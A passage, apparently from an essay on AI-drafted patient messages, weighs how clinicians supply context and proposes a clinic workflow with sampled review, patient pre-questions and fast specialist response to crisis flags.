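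But a clinician who supplies context still has to decide what follows from it, and she may misjudge that as badly as she misjudges a scan. None of the trials described here tested whether patients do better when their own clinicians supply facts about them and the output is updated with those facts. Until a trial does, the case for collecting context this way rests on theory and on clear examples in which the missing fact settles the question, such as when a doctor is stopping a drug.

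A clinic can reduce review and still collect context. It could check low-risk drafts only occasionally, and let the patient answer one or two questions before the software produces anything. When a message is flagged as a possible crisis, a specialist could respond at once while the software sent the patient's own doctor a request for anything the specialist should know. Ruth would get a call within minutes, and the caller might learn about her brother before they spoke. Someone would still have to read the other drafts for errors like the missed ketoacidosis, which a careful reader of the message could catch.
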